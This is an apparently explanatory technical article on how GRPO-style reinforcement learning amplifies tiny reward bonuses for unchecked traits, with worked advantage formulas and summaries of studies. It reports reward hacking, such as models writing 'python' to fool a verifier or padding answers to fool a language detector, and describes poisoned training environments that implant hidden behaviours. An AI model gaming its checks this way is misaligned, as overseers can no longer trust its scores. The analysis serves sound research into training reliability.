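# How reinforcement learning turns small reward bonuses for unchecked behavior into habits

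## Rewards, checks and the behavior they leave open

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, a coding environment (a set of programming tasks and the program that scores the solutions) might give 0 to a solution that fails its tests, 1.00 to one that passes, and 1.01 to one that passes and has a comment above every function. The comments are harmless, and every check passes with or without them. Whether the trained model comments every function depends on quantities that a careful person can mostly estimate before training starts.

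### The training loop

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, traces the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Earlier methods scored responses with a second model that had learned human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs generated code against unit tests. The part of the environment that decides whether a response is correct is called the verifier.

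*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the whole training procedure in about a dozen lines. The algorithm draws a task, and the model produces a response, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its current probabilities. The algorithm then scores the response and stores the score. Once enough scored responses have accumulated, it adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and the cycle repeats. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same cycle, except that a learned reward model does the scoring.

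In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, because what training changes is a probability distribution over responses, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for response $y$ to task $x$ under weights $\theta$. One sampled attempt is a rollout. The rule for adjusting the weights is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mu(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

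The left side is the direction to move the weights to raise average reward fastest. On the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes one particular response more likely. The bracket in front of it is the reward minus a baseline $\mu(x)$, a difference that *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) and most of the literature call the advantage. The update therefore pushes each response's probability up or down in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the baseline, averaged over many rollouts.

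The baseline reduces noise. Without it, the formula is REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm whose estimates vary a great deal from batch to batch. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this weakness as the motive for later designs. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) notes that subtracting a number that depends only on the task leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so pushing them all equally has no net effect.

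Something has to supply $\mu(x)$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek-R1 made standard, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task and uses their mean reward. If two of four rollouts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. (Standard GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which matters a good deal when the differences are small.)

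The update uses a single score to adjust the probability of the whole response, without singling out the tokens that earned the reward. A comment above a function in a passing program is therefore reinforced as much as the loop that solves the problem. This usually does no harm, because passing programs without comments are reinforced equally and the two effects cancel on average. They stop cancelling when programs with comments earn more or less reward than programs without them.

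### The reward gap

A trait is a feature of responses that no check is meant to reward or punish. Let $p$, the trait rate, be the probability that a rollout shows the trait. Let $b$, the bonus, be the extra reward a correct response gets for showing the trait, on top of the 1 it gets for being correct. In the opening case, $b$ is 0.01. Let $f$ be the fraction of training tasks whose environments give the bonus. If one task in ten comes from the coding environment above, and no other environment rewards comments, $f$ is 0.1.

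The reward gap is the difference in expected reward between responses with the trait and responses without it. Suppose that, on some task, responses with the trait are correct with probability $q_1$ and the others with probability $q_0$. Then

$$\text{gap} \;=\; q_1(1+b) - q_0 .$$

If the trait has no bearing on correctness, both probabilities equal some $q$ and the gap is $qb$. At $q = 0.6$ and $b = 0.01$ the gap is 0.006, and it rises toward 0.01 as the policy gets better at the task. If the trait does interfere with correctness, breaking just one correct program in a hundred cancels a bonus of 0.01. Bonuses this small can therefore favor only traits that almost never make a program incorrect, such as a word, a style of comment, or one library out of several that would work equally well.

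Among correct responses, the reward gap between those with the trait and those without it is exactly $b$, however hard the task. This comparison matters more as training succeeds, because more groups become all correct. Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward produce no gradient, and Gupta and Joshi note that they are common even when the verifier is right. An all-correct group would normally be one of these, but the bonus makes its rewards differ, and the trait is the only source of that difference. In a mixed group, the one-point difference between right and wrong is much larger than the bonus in any single comparison. But if the trait is unrelated to correctness, that larger difference favors the trait as often as it counts against it.

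The usual measure of a verifier's quality is its error rate, which doesn't capture any of this. An error rate counts incorrect responses accepted (false positives) and correct ones rejected (false negatives). The verifier in the opening case makes neither mistake, so a test on a thousand known-good and known-bad programs would show an error rate of zero.

### Random and systematic scoring errors

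A high error rate need not create a reward gap between correct responses with and without the trait. Suppose the verifier randomly accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of incorrect responses and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that the expected difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect response then shrinks from 1 to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. With both rates at 20%, the difference is 0.6, so learning slows but keeps the same direction. Between two correct responses, one with the trait and one without, the expected difference is zero. One may receive more reward by chance in one batch, and the other may receive more in the next.

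Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the distinction this way. A random error is independent of the task and the response once the true correctness is fixed. A systematic error is a function of them, for instance of whether the response contains a certain keyword. The policy can learn to produce the keyword; it cannot learn to produce luck. (An error can also be systematic and still out of reach. If a verifier rejects every answer to a certain task, every rollout in the group suffers alike and none gains on the others.)

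They trained two small models on sums of long decimal numbers and planted errors in an otherwise exact verifier to see what each kind of error does. The figures below are the percentage of new test problems that the trained models solved in a single attempt.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
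| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |

Random errors can harm training, as OLMo's drop to 80.0 shows, and Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped at random. But Qwen lost only about three points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers, and nearly its entire score when the verifier rewarded the word "python". Under that rule, the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, which earned the reward without solving the problem. Egashira and colleagues also found that narrowing a systematic error could make training worse. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer produced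 worse results than one that accepted them on both sides, even though its initial error rate was lower.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to bonuses. There the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a formatting marker and rewarded correct answers that did not, so the reward gap between correct answers was a full point. The marker was the most common formatting pattern under exact scoring. The models first unlearned it and then learned arithmetic about as well as before, so their test scores did not show that their writing had changed. In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected correct answers in English. Qwen began answering in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that fooled the language detector. These cases closely resemble the opening one, except that the reward gap was a hundred times larger.

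Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested an explicit bonus in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied tasks graded by another language model, and treated the grade as true quality plus a bias term plus noise. They introduced the bias themselves by adding 0.5 to the grade whenever a response showed a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of eight settings. Half a point is again a large bonus, and they gave it to poor responses as well as good ones, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how small the bonus $b$ can be.

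A trigger can also be systematic but unreliable. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" rule fire only half the time, the model no longer exploited it and training ran close to normal. A wrong answer containing "python" then received 0.5 on average, while correct arithmetic received 1 every time. An unreliable bonus can still reinforce behavior when it is added to the reward for correctness, because the model can get both. A bonus of 0.01 given half the time adds 0.005 on average, which is smaller and noisier but still positive.

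### Where a bonus comes from

Someone may add the bonus deliberately. A poisoned environment is one that its author has altered so that models trained on it learn a behavior the trainer did not choose. The author needs no access to the model or the training code, only a trainer who uses the environment. Research on related attacks suggests that this is realistic. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider can implant a hidden behavior through the training tasks alone, by poisoning under 2% of the data and leaving the verifier unchanged. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports near-perfect success from a compromised environment that corrupted 2.3–5% of the data, though the model there learned by imitating collected examples, not from rewards. In classical reinforcement learning, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and Oprea, 2026) considers developers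 who release maliciously altered simulators, and the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* corrupts 3% of the data through third-party agents that the victim trains with. None of these attacks works by adding a small bonus to the reward for correct work, so their percentages do not carry over to $b$ and $f$.

The other source of these bonuses is accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a playful personality that gave higher scores to answers with goblins in them. Less obviously, a bonus can come from a flaky test, one that passes or fails unpredictably on unchanged code. *AgentAssay* (2026) puts the flaky share of test failures in large software projects at 2–16%. Flakiness that affects all programs equally is random error, but flakiness often has specific causes. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability, computing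 resources and the installation of dependencies among them. Programs depend on each of these to different degrees, so a flaky test can favor some programs over others.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistics task on which some models began by installing the standard Python data-science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container crashed before they had written any of the solution. Writing the mathematics with only the standard library avoided that installation. Tight limits, in Anthropic's words, "inadvertently reward very efficient strategies". This effect distorts scores in evaluations like Anthropic's, and in a training environment the same limits would reward the leaner coding style.

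A flaky test can create such a bonus even when every reward in the log is 0 or 1. If correct programs with the trait pass the test 99% of the time and correct programs without it pass 98% of the time, the trait raises the expected reward by 0.01, though the rewards are much noisier than they would be with an explicit bonus of that size. Screening catches only the flakier tests. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a filter that ran candidate tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software-engineering environments, three times to check for consistency and discarded 6.8% of them. A test that fails one time in a hundred would pass all three runs 97% of the time.

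Small reward gaps of this kind are probably common, but finding one in a training run does not establish whether it matters. That depends on how large an advantage the bonus produces after the comparison within the group, because the update works on advantages. It also depends on whether the policy ever samples the trait, because the bonus can only reinforce responses that occur. If the trait does occur, its effect depends on how fast $p$ grows from one update to the next and whether the run is long enough for the growth to show. The combination of $b$ and $f$ must also be sufficient, since a bonus that would establish the trait if every task gave it may fail to do so when only one task in a thousand does.

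## Working out the advantage a bonus produces

Common training algorithms turn rewards into advantages differently, so a bonus of 0.01 can produce an advantage difference of 0.01 under one algorithm and 3 under another. This difference, called the trait's lead, is the advantage of a correct rollout with the trait minus the advantage of a correct rollout without it in the same group.

### From reward to advantage

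Let $r_i$ be the reward of rollout $i$ and $\bar r$ the mean reward in its group of $G$. Three methods subtract a baseline and stop there:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{REINFORCE with a baseline:}\quad & A_i = r_i - \mu(x)\\
\text{Leave-one-out:}\quad & A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\\
\text{Dr. GRPO:}\quad & A_i = r_i - \bar r
\end{aligned}
$$

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", is GRPO without the division by the spread of rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the leave-one-out advantage is the Dr. GRPO advantage multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The learning rate absorbs this constant. Neither method divides the bonus by the spread of rewards, so a rollout that earns a bonus $b$ has an advantage higher than an otherwise equal rollout's by $b$ under Dr. GRPO, or by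 $8b/7$ under leave-one-out with eight rollouts.

This holds only for a bonus that depends on the response alone. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that subtracting the group mean distorts a bonus that depends on the other rollouts, such as one for differing from them. With eight rollouts, a bonus for pairwise diversity has three sevenths of its proper weight.

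Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has no groups. It trains a second network to predict, at each token, the reward that the response will end up with. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give its advantage, in the usual setting without time discounting, as a weighted sum of prediction errors:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

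Here $V(s_t)$ is the prediction at token $t$, the reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, and $\lambda$, commonly 0.95, shrinks the contribution of later errors. With $\lambda=1$, the sum equals the final reward minus the current prediction, and the lead is $b$ again. With $\lambda=0.95$, a comment written 100 tokens before the end receives only 0.6% of the bonus directly. The rest comes through the predictions, once the second network has learned that commented programs score 0.01 higher. That difference may well be too small to distinguish from the network's ordinary prediction error.

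Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards in the group, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Batch-level normalization still subtracts the group mean but divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which may hold hundreds of groups. A bonus of $b$ then produces a lead of $b/\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ in every group.

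Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, treat rewards with several components, such as correctness and format. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, standardizes each component $k$ within the group and then takes a weighted sum:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A final step normalizes these sums across the batch. GDPO's effect on a bonus depends on how the bonus is configured. If the verifier has already combined it with the other rewards into a single number, GDPO acts as GRPO with a batch step added. If the bonus is a separate component with values 0 and 0.01, the division brings it to full size in every group. If it is a separate component with values 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.01, the bonus stays small because the weight is applied after the division.

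### Eight rollouts and a bonus of 0.01

If one of eight correct programs in a group has a comment above every function, it receives a reward of 1.01 and the other seven receive 1.00. The mean is 1.00125, so the commented program is 0.00875 above the mean and the others are 0.00125 below it. The standard deviation is only 0.0033 because the rewards differ only by the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives the commented program an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

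The bonus has cancelled out of these figures. If $j$ of the $G$ correct rollouts have the trait, the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{j(G-j)}/G$ and the advantages are

$$A_{\text{trait}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-j}{j}},\qquad A_{\text{plain}}=-\sqrt{\frac{j}{G-j}} .$$

Fatemi and colleagues derive the same expressions for pass/fail rewards, with the number of correct rollouts in place of $j$, and note that scaling the reward leaves them unchanged. A bonus of 0.001 or 0.5 would therefore also give advantages of +2.65 and −0.38. A rollout with the trait leads one without it by 3.02 here, and the lead is smallest, at 2, when half the group has the trait. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{G/(G-1)}$ (*SPPO*, 2026) and changes the advantages to +2.47 and −0.35.

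Training therefore pushes down the probability of seven correct programs. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can get a negative advantage when the total reward includes other components. In an all-correct group with a bonus, every response that lacks the trait gets a negative advantage if at least one other response has it.

If four of the eight programs fail and one of the four correct ones has the comments, the rewards are one 1.01, three 1.00s and four 0s. The standard deviation is 0.501, almost all of it from the difference between correct and failed programs. GRPO gives the commented program an advantage of +1.015, the other correct programs +0.995 and the failures −1.000. The comments add 0.02 to the advantage, about a 150th of what they added in the all-correct group. The table compares the methods.

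| Method | Trait's lead, 8 of 8 correct | Trait's lead, 4 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline, Dr. GRPO, PPO with $\lambda=1$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| GRPO | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Batch-level normalization, batch half of each kind | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| GDPO, bonus as its own component, before the batch step | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| GDPO, bonus as a 0/1 component with weight 0.01, before the batch step | 0.03 | 0.03 |

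Bay and Yearick prove an identity that converts these leads into update sizes. For pass/fail rewards, a group's GRPO update is the average direction that favors its correct rollouts minus the average direction that favors its incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. An all-correct group with a bonus also has only two reward values, so the same algebra applies with the trait in place of correctness. When one program in eight has comments, the multiplier is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split pass/fail group. Under GRPO, a group that differs only in its comments therefore moves the model about two thirds as hard as one that differs in whether the code works. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the multipliers are 0.0011 and 0.25, so the group that differs only in its comments moves the model less than half a percent as hard.

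The cancellation also shows up in training, though the most direct test concerns groups in which every rollout fails. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, with a reward of 10 for success. A further reward for predicting the next observation could change an episode's total by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. In groups where every episode failed, that small term supplied the differences that GRPO magnified. Wang set its weight to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in those groups were between 7.2 and 9.1 at all three settings, with no trend, and every run ended at a success rate of 0% or 1%, against 49.5% without the prediction reward. The models had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. (The advantages exceed 2.65 because this software pooled up to 200 steps into one group,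 and a rare event in a larger pool stands further from the mean.)

When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to 51.6%, close to the 52.6% of a run with neither the division nor the prediction reward. A version that normalized the prediction reward separately, as GDPO does, did not collapse but ended below the ordinary baseline, at 31.2% and 42.2% in two runs. The collapse need not carry over to all-correct groups, because a rollout that shows the trait but answers incorrectly loses a full point and makes the group mixed. But the finding that a tenfold change in a small reward barely changed the advantages does carry over.

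### Where the size of the bonus matters again

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, work out the limit of the cancellation. They added up to 0.05 in either direction to the reward of responses that agreed with the majority answer, and derived the exact advantage in groups where all responses agree. In the notation used here, for one trait rollout in eight, the constant $\epsilon$ leaves the fraction

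$$\frac{0.33\,b}{0.33\,b+\epsilon}$$

of the full advantage. Their software sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-6}$. The recommender study by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, uses $10^{-4}$. The choice decides how small a bonus can get before GRPO stops enlarging it fully.

| Bonus $b$ | Share of full advantage, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ | Share of full advantage, $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ |
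|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 97% | 25% |
| 0.00001 | 77% | 3% |

The constant $\epsilon$ hardly matters for a bonus of 0.01, but it would matter for the tiny score differences that come from rounding or a timing term. A trainer can also raise it deliberately. Raising it to 0.1 cuts the commented program's advantage from 2.65 to 0.08 but shrinks the advantages in an evenly split pass/fail group by only a sixth. Number formats can also erase small bonuses. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in model training, has steps of about 0.008 just above 1, so software that stored rewards in it would round a reward of 1.003 to 1.

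A bonus produces a much smaller advantage when it takes the form of a slightly higher chance of passing. The flaky test, for example, passes correct programs 99% of the time with the trait and 98% without it. When one of the eight correct programs in each group has the trait, all eight pass 86% of the time, and GRPO assigns no advantages. In most of the remaining groups, a single program fails and gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38 each. Averaged over all groups, the program with the trait has an advantage about 0.03 higher than the others, which is a hundredth of the gap that an explicit bonus of the same expected size produces.

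Li and colleagues prove that with eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a group with any differences lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. No such bound holds for fractional rewards. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films from Reddit threads, some of which had replies from dozens of people. When they averaged the reward over everyone who had replied, a film suggested by one person in 40 could earn the same advantage as a film suggested by all 40. One such run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged, but a Qwen model trained normally on the same kind of reward once they controlled the length of its lists. They say their bound describes the worst case.

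Averaging many runs is a natural fix for a flaky test, but it turns a difference in the chance of passing into a difference in scores, such as 0.99 against 0.98, which GRPO does enlarge. Rewards that count the fraction of tests passed can have the same effect.

### How many groups are all correct

If the policy solves a task with probability $q$, all $G$ rollouts are correct with probability $q^G$. For eight rollouts, this is 1.7% at $q=0.6$, 43% at 0.9, 66% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. Larger groups delay the rise but don't prevent it. At $q=0.95$, sixteen rollouts are all correct 44% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied this arithmetic to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

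All-correct groups can account for most of the trait's average lead well before they are common. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight shows the trait, and that rollout is correct. At $q=0.6$, where the model still fails four attempts in ten, the other seven are all correct in only 2.8% of cases. The lead in those cases is 3.02, so they contribute 0.085 to the average, while the remaining 97% contribute about 0.02. The all-correct groups therefore account for roughly four fifths of the average lead. At $q=0.95$ they account for nearly all of it, and the average is about twenty times larger, although neither the bonus nor the environment has changed.

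Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on eight problems until the model solved them all. The reward signal then vanished, leaving only the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the reward had included a bonus, only that penalty would have counteracted it.

Some researchers deliberately train on the idle groups. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on about 4,300 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, and tested various extra rewards. On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO reached an average of 38.7 over eight benchmarks. Adding the score of a separate reward model raised this average to 40.2, while adding a reward for unusual approaches lowered it to 35.1, slightly below the untrained model's 35.8. Gwak and Ritter report a gain of about two points from their own small adjustments after training on 30 competition problems. These effects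 on benchmark scores are modest, and neither team measured how a trait spreads. But they suggest that an extra reward in all-correct groups changes the model, for better or worse depending on what the reward encourages.

### Filters that drop groups

Many training setups discard uninformative groups and sample others to fill the batch. Bay and Yearick trace this practice to DAPO, a variant of GRPO with "dynamic sampling". With pass/fail rewards, discarding groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong is the same as discarding groups whose rewards have zero variance. With a bonus, the two filters can give different results. A filter on accuracy discards the group of eight correct programs regardless of their comments, while a filter on reward variance keeps it because some programs earn 1.01 and others 1.00.

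The variance filter can even raise the share of groups in which the bonus alone drives the update. Suppose there are 100 groups: 85 all-correct ones with identical rewards, 10 mixed ones, and 5 all-correct ones in which only the bonus varies. Filtering on variance leaves 15 groups, and the bonus alone drives a third of them. Filtering on accuracy leaves only the 10 mixed groups, where the trait's lead is about 0.02 or 0.03. The result depends on which logged quantity the filter uses. In their mathematics and coding runs, Liu and colleagues set it to the sequence reward, which includes every component. A filter set to "accuracy" is no safer if the software fills that field with the total reward.

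Accuracy filters also have drawbacks. In Wang's experiments, dropping the all-fail groups prevented the collapse but left success at 39.6%, about ten points below the baseline. It also removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that setting unanimous groups aside also biases the remaining advantages, so that correct answers on hard tasks get less credit than they should. Before any division by the standard deviation, this error is the same for every rollout in a group, so it doesn't create or remove a lead for the trait.

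### What Adam adds

A trainer who drops the standard deviation still has another rescaling step, in the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$), and moves the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon_{\text{Adam}}}$$

in the direction that raises the objective. Multiplying every reward in the run by 0.01 divides both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by 100 and leaves the step almost as it was. Adam thus removes the overall scale of the advantages.

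Adam does not change the proportions within a batch, because the software sums the gradients of all groups before Adam acts. If mixed groups contribute differences of 1 and the bonus contributes differences of 0.01, the contributions keep that ratio in both the sum and the step. Adam therefore cannot enlarge the contribution of an all-correct group separately, as GRPO's division does.

The exception is when a model trained without standard-deviation normalization solves nearly every task, because most of the remaining reward signal may then come from the bonus. As the larger gradients of earlier training fade from $v$, Adam enlarges what remains. This takes roughly 20 updates with a decay setting of 0.95, and 1,000 with 0.999. Batch-level normalization has the same weakness without the delay. If one group in 100 is evenly split and the rest are all correct, the batch standard deviation falls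 to about 0.05 and the trait's lead rises to 0.2. In practice, sampling noise, the penalty for drift and a few unsolved tasks all counteract this, since each adds gradient that does not shrink with the bonus.

### NVIDIA's GDPO study

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO because GRPO discards the size of reward differences. With two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards, the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. They object that satisfying two criteria produces no larger an advantage than satisfying one. A reward difference of 0.01 between the two rollouts would also give −0.71 and +0.71.

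The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. Each output earned a reward of 0 or 1 for its format and another from −3 to 3 for how well its calls matched the correct ones. Training ran for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are averages over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
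| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The result is consistent with normalization lifting a minor reward enough for the model to learn it, but this does not fully explain the drop from 4.74% to 0%. A model that was only learning the format slowly would have stayed near its starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the division made training unstable. The format reward was also far from tiny, at one point against a range of six.

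The second experiment is more relevant to the size of a reward. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. They varied the weight of the second reward. They also tried a version that gave the length reward only to correct answers, which is how the bonus $b$ works. The table shows the share of responses over the limit on AIME, a hard competition benchmark. Before training, that share was 85.6%.

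| Weight of length reward | GRPO, paid always | GDPO, paid always | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

When every short answer earned the length reward, halving the reward's weight changed almost nothing under GRPO. Cutting it to a quarter clearly increased long answers, though the model still kept to the limit 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than correctness. Group normalization probably contributes, because the weight cancels in every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, all-wrong groups no longer contributed, and the weight had a steady effect under GRPO. That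 is consistent with the weight not canceling in groups that mix right and wrong answers, although Liu and colleagues did not break their results down by type of group.

GDPO usually produced more accurate models than GRPO. With the length reward at full weight, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME when trained with GDPO and 23.1% when trained with GRPO. In the GRPO run, the correctness reward began to decline after about 400 steps. In coding runs with rewards for passing tests, for length and for running without errors, the two methods had similar pass rates, and GDPO's programs had somewhat fewer errors.

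The trainers chose and logged all of these rewards, and wanted the model to earn them. The study shows that a reward's weight can be a poor guide to its influence under group normalization. But the smallest weight in the sweep was 25 times a bonus of 0.01, so the study does not show that a bonus that small would have had the same result.

### What removing the standard deviation costs

Dr. GRPO and, according to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 leave out the division by the standard deviation, so this is a practical option. The main drawback is that tasks the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves get less weight. On the mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick analyzed, such tasks receive 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest tasks, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Without the division,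 Liu and colleagues' tool-calling models lost about one point of accuracy as well as the format.

Other results favor removing the division, mostly where rewards are noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division makes updates noisiest for tasks with little variation in reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out improved quality and diversity when a learned model gave graded scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes, traced their overconfidence to the division, and largely corrected that overconfidence by removing it.

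Batch-level scaling sacrifices less performance than these comparisons might suggest. Li and colleagues ran their per-person baseline with group scaling and with batch scaling in ten combinations of model and dataset, all with rewards of 0 or 1. Switching to batch scaling changed the share of suitable titles that the models found by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points. With a bonus of 0.01 in a batch that still has many failures, the same switch would cut the trait's lead in all-correct groups from 3.02 to a few hundredths.

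## Checking that the trait is sampled often enough

A bonus changes the model only through groups in which some rollouts show the trait and others do not. If all eight correct programs in a group have comments, or none do, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Methods without groups, such as PPO, also can't reinforce a trait the policy never produces. To know whether a bonus matters, a trainer therefore needs to estimate before training how often the policy shows the trait.

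### The chance of an informative group

Call a group informative if it contains rollouts both with and without the trait. Each rollout shows the trait with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ rollouts show it with probability $p^G$ and none does with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G .$$

The table applies this to a run of 200 updates, each with 64 groups of eight rollouts, for a total of 12,800 groups and 102,400 rollouts. It assumes that every task gives the bonus and every rollout is correct.

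| Trait rate $p$ | Chance that a group of 8 is informative | Expected informative groups in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 102 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 989 |
| 10% | 57% | 7,290 |
| 50% | 99% | 12,700 |

At low rates, the expected number of informative groups is close to the number of rollouts times $p$. A trait that appears once in a thousand rollouts would still produce about a hundred informative groups in this fairly small run. If only one task in ten gives the bonus, the expected number is a tenth as large.

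The formula also gives the chance that a group mixes right and wrong answers, with the success rate in place of $p$. Bay and Yearick ran GRPO on 6,000 simulated prompts and found that the formula tracked the share of groups without any signal almost perfectly from step to step. The formula is less accurate when $p$ differs between tasks, as it often does. If a trait with an average rate of 1% appears at a rate of 10% on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, the chance of an informative group falls from 7.7% to 5.7%.

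How strongly an informative group pushes the model depends on the algorithm. *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the sample standard deviation, the squared advantages in any group of $G$ answers with two reward values add up to $G-1$. A group of eight correct programs therefore has the same total whether one or four of them are commented. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that without the division, the expected push toward the higher-reward of two answers is $(G-1)\,p(1-p)$ times the reward gap, where $p$ is the trait rate. At a trait rate of 1%, that push is about 4% of what it is at 50%.

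### Successful groups in a puzzle world

The number of such groups a run needs has to be found by experiment. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch so that they could set how often a model tried an action before reinforcement learning began. The models played text puzzles. In a typical one, a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed attempt returns only the word "nothing", so one failure with the key may be bad luck, but after two the hammer is the better choice.

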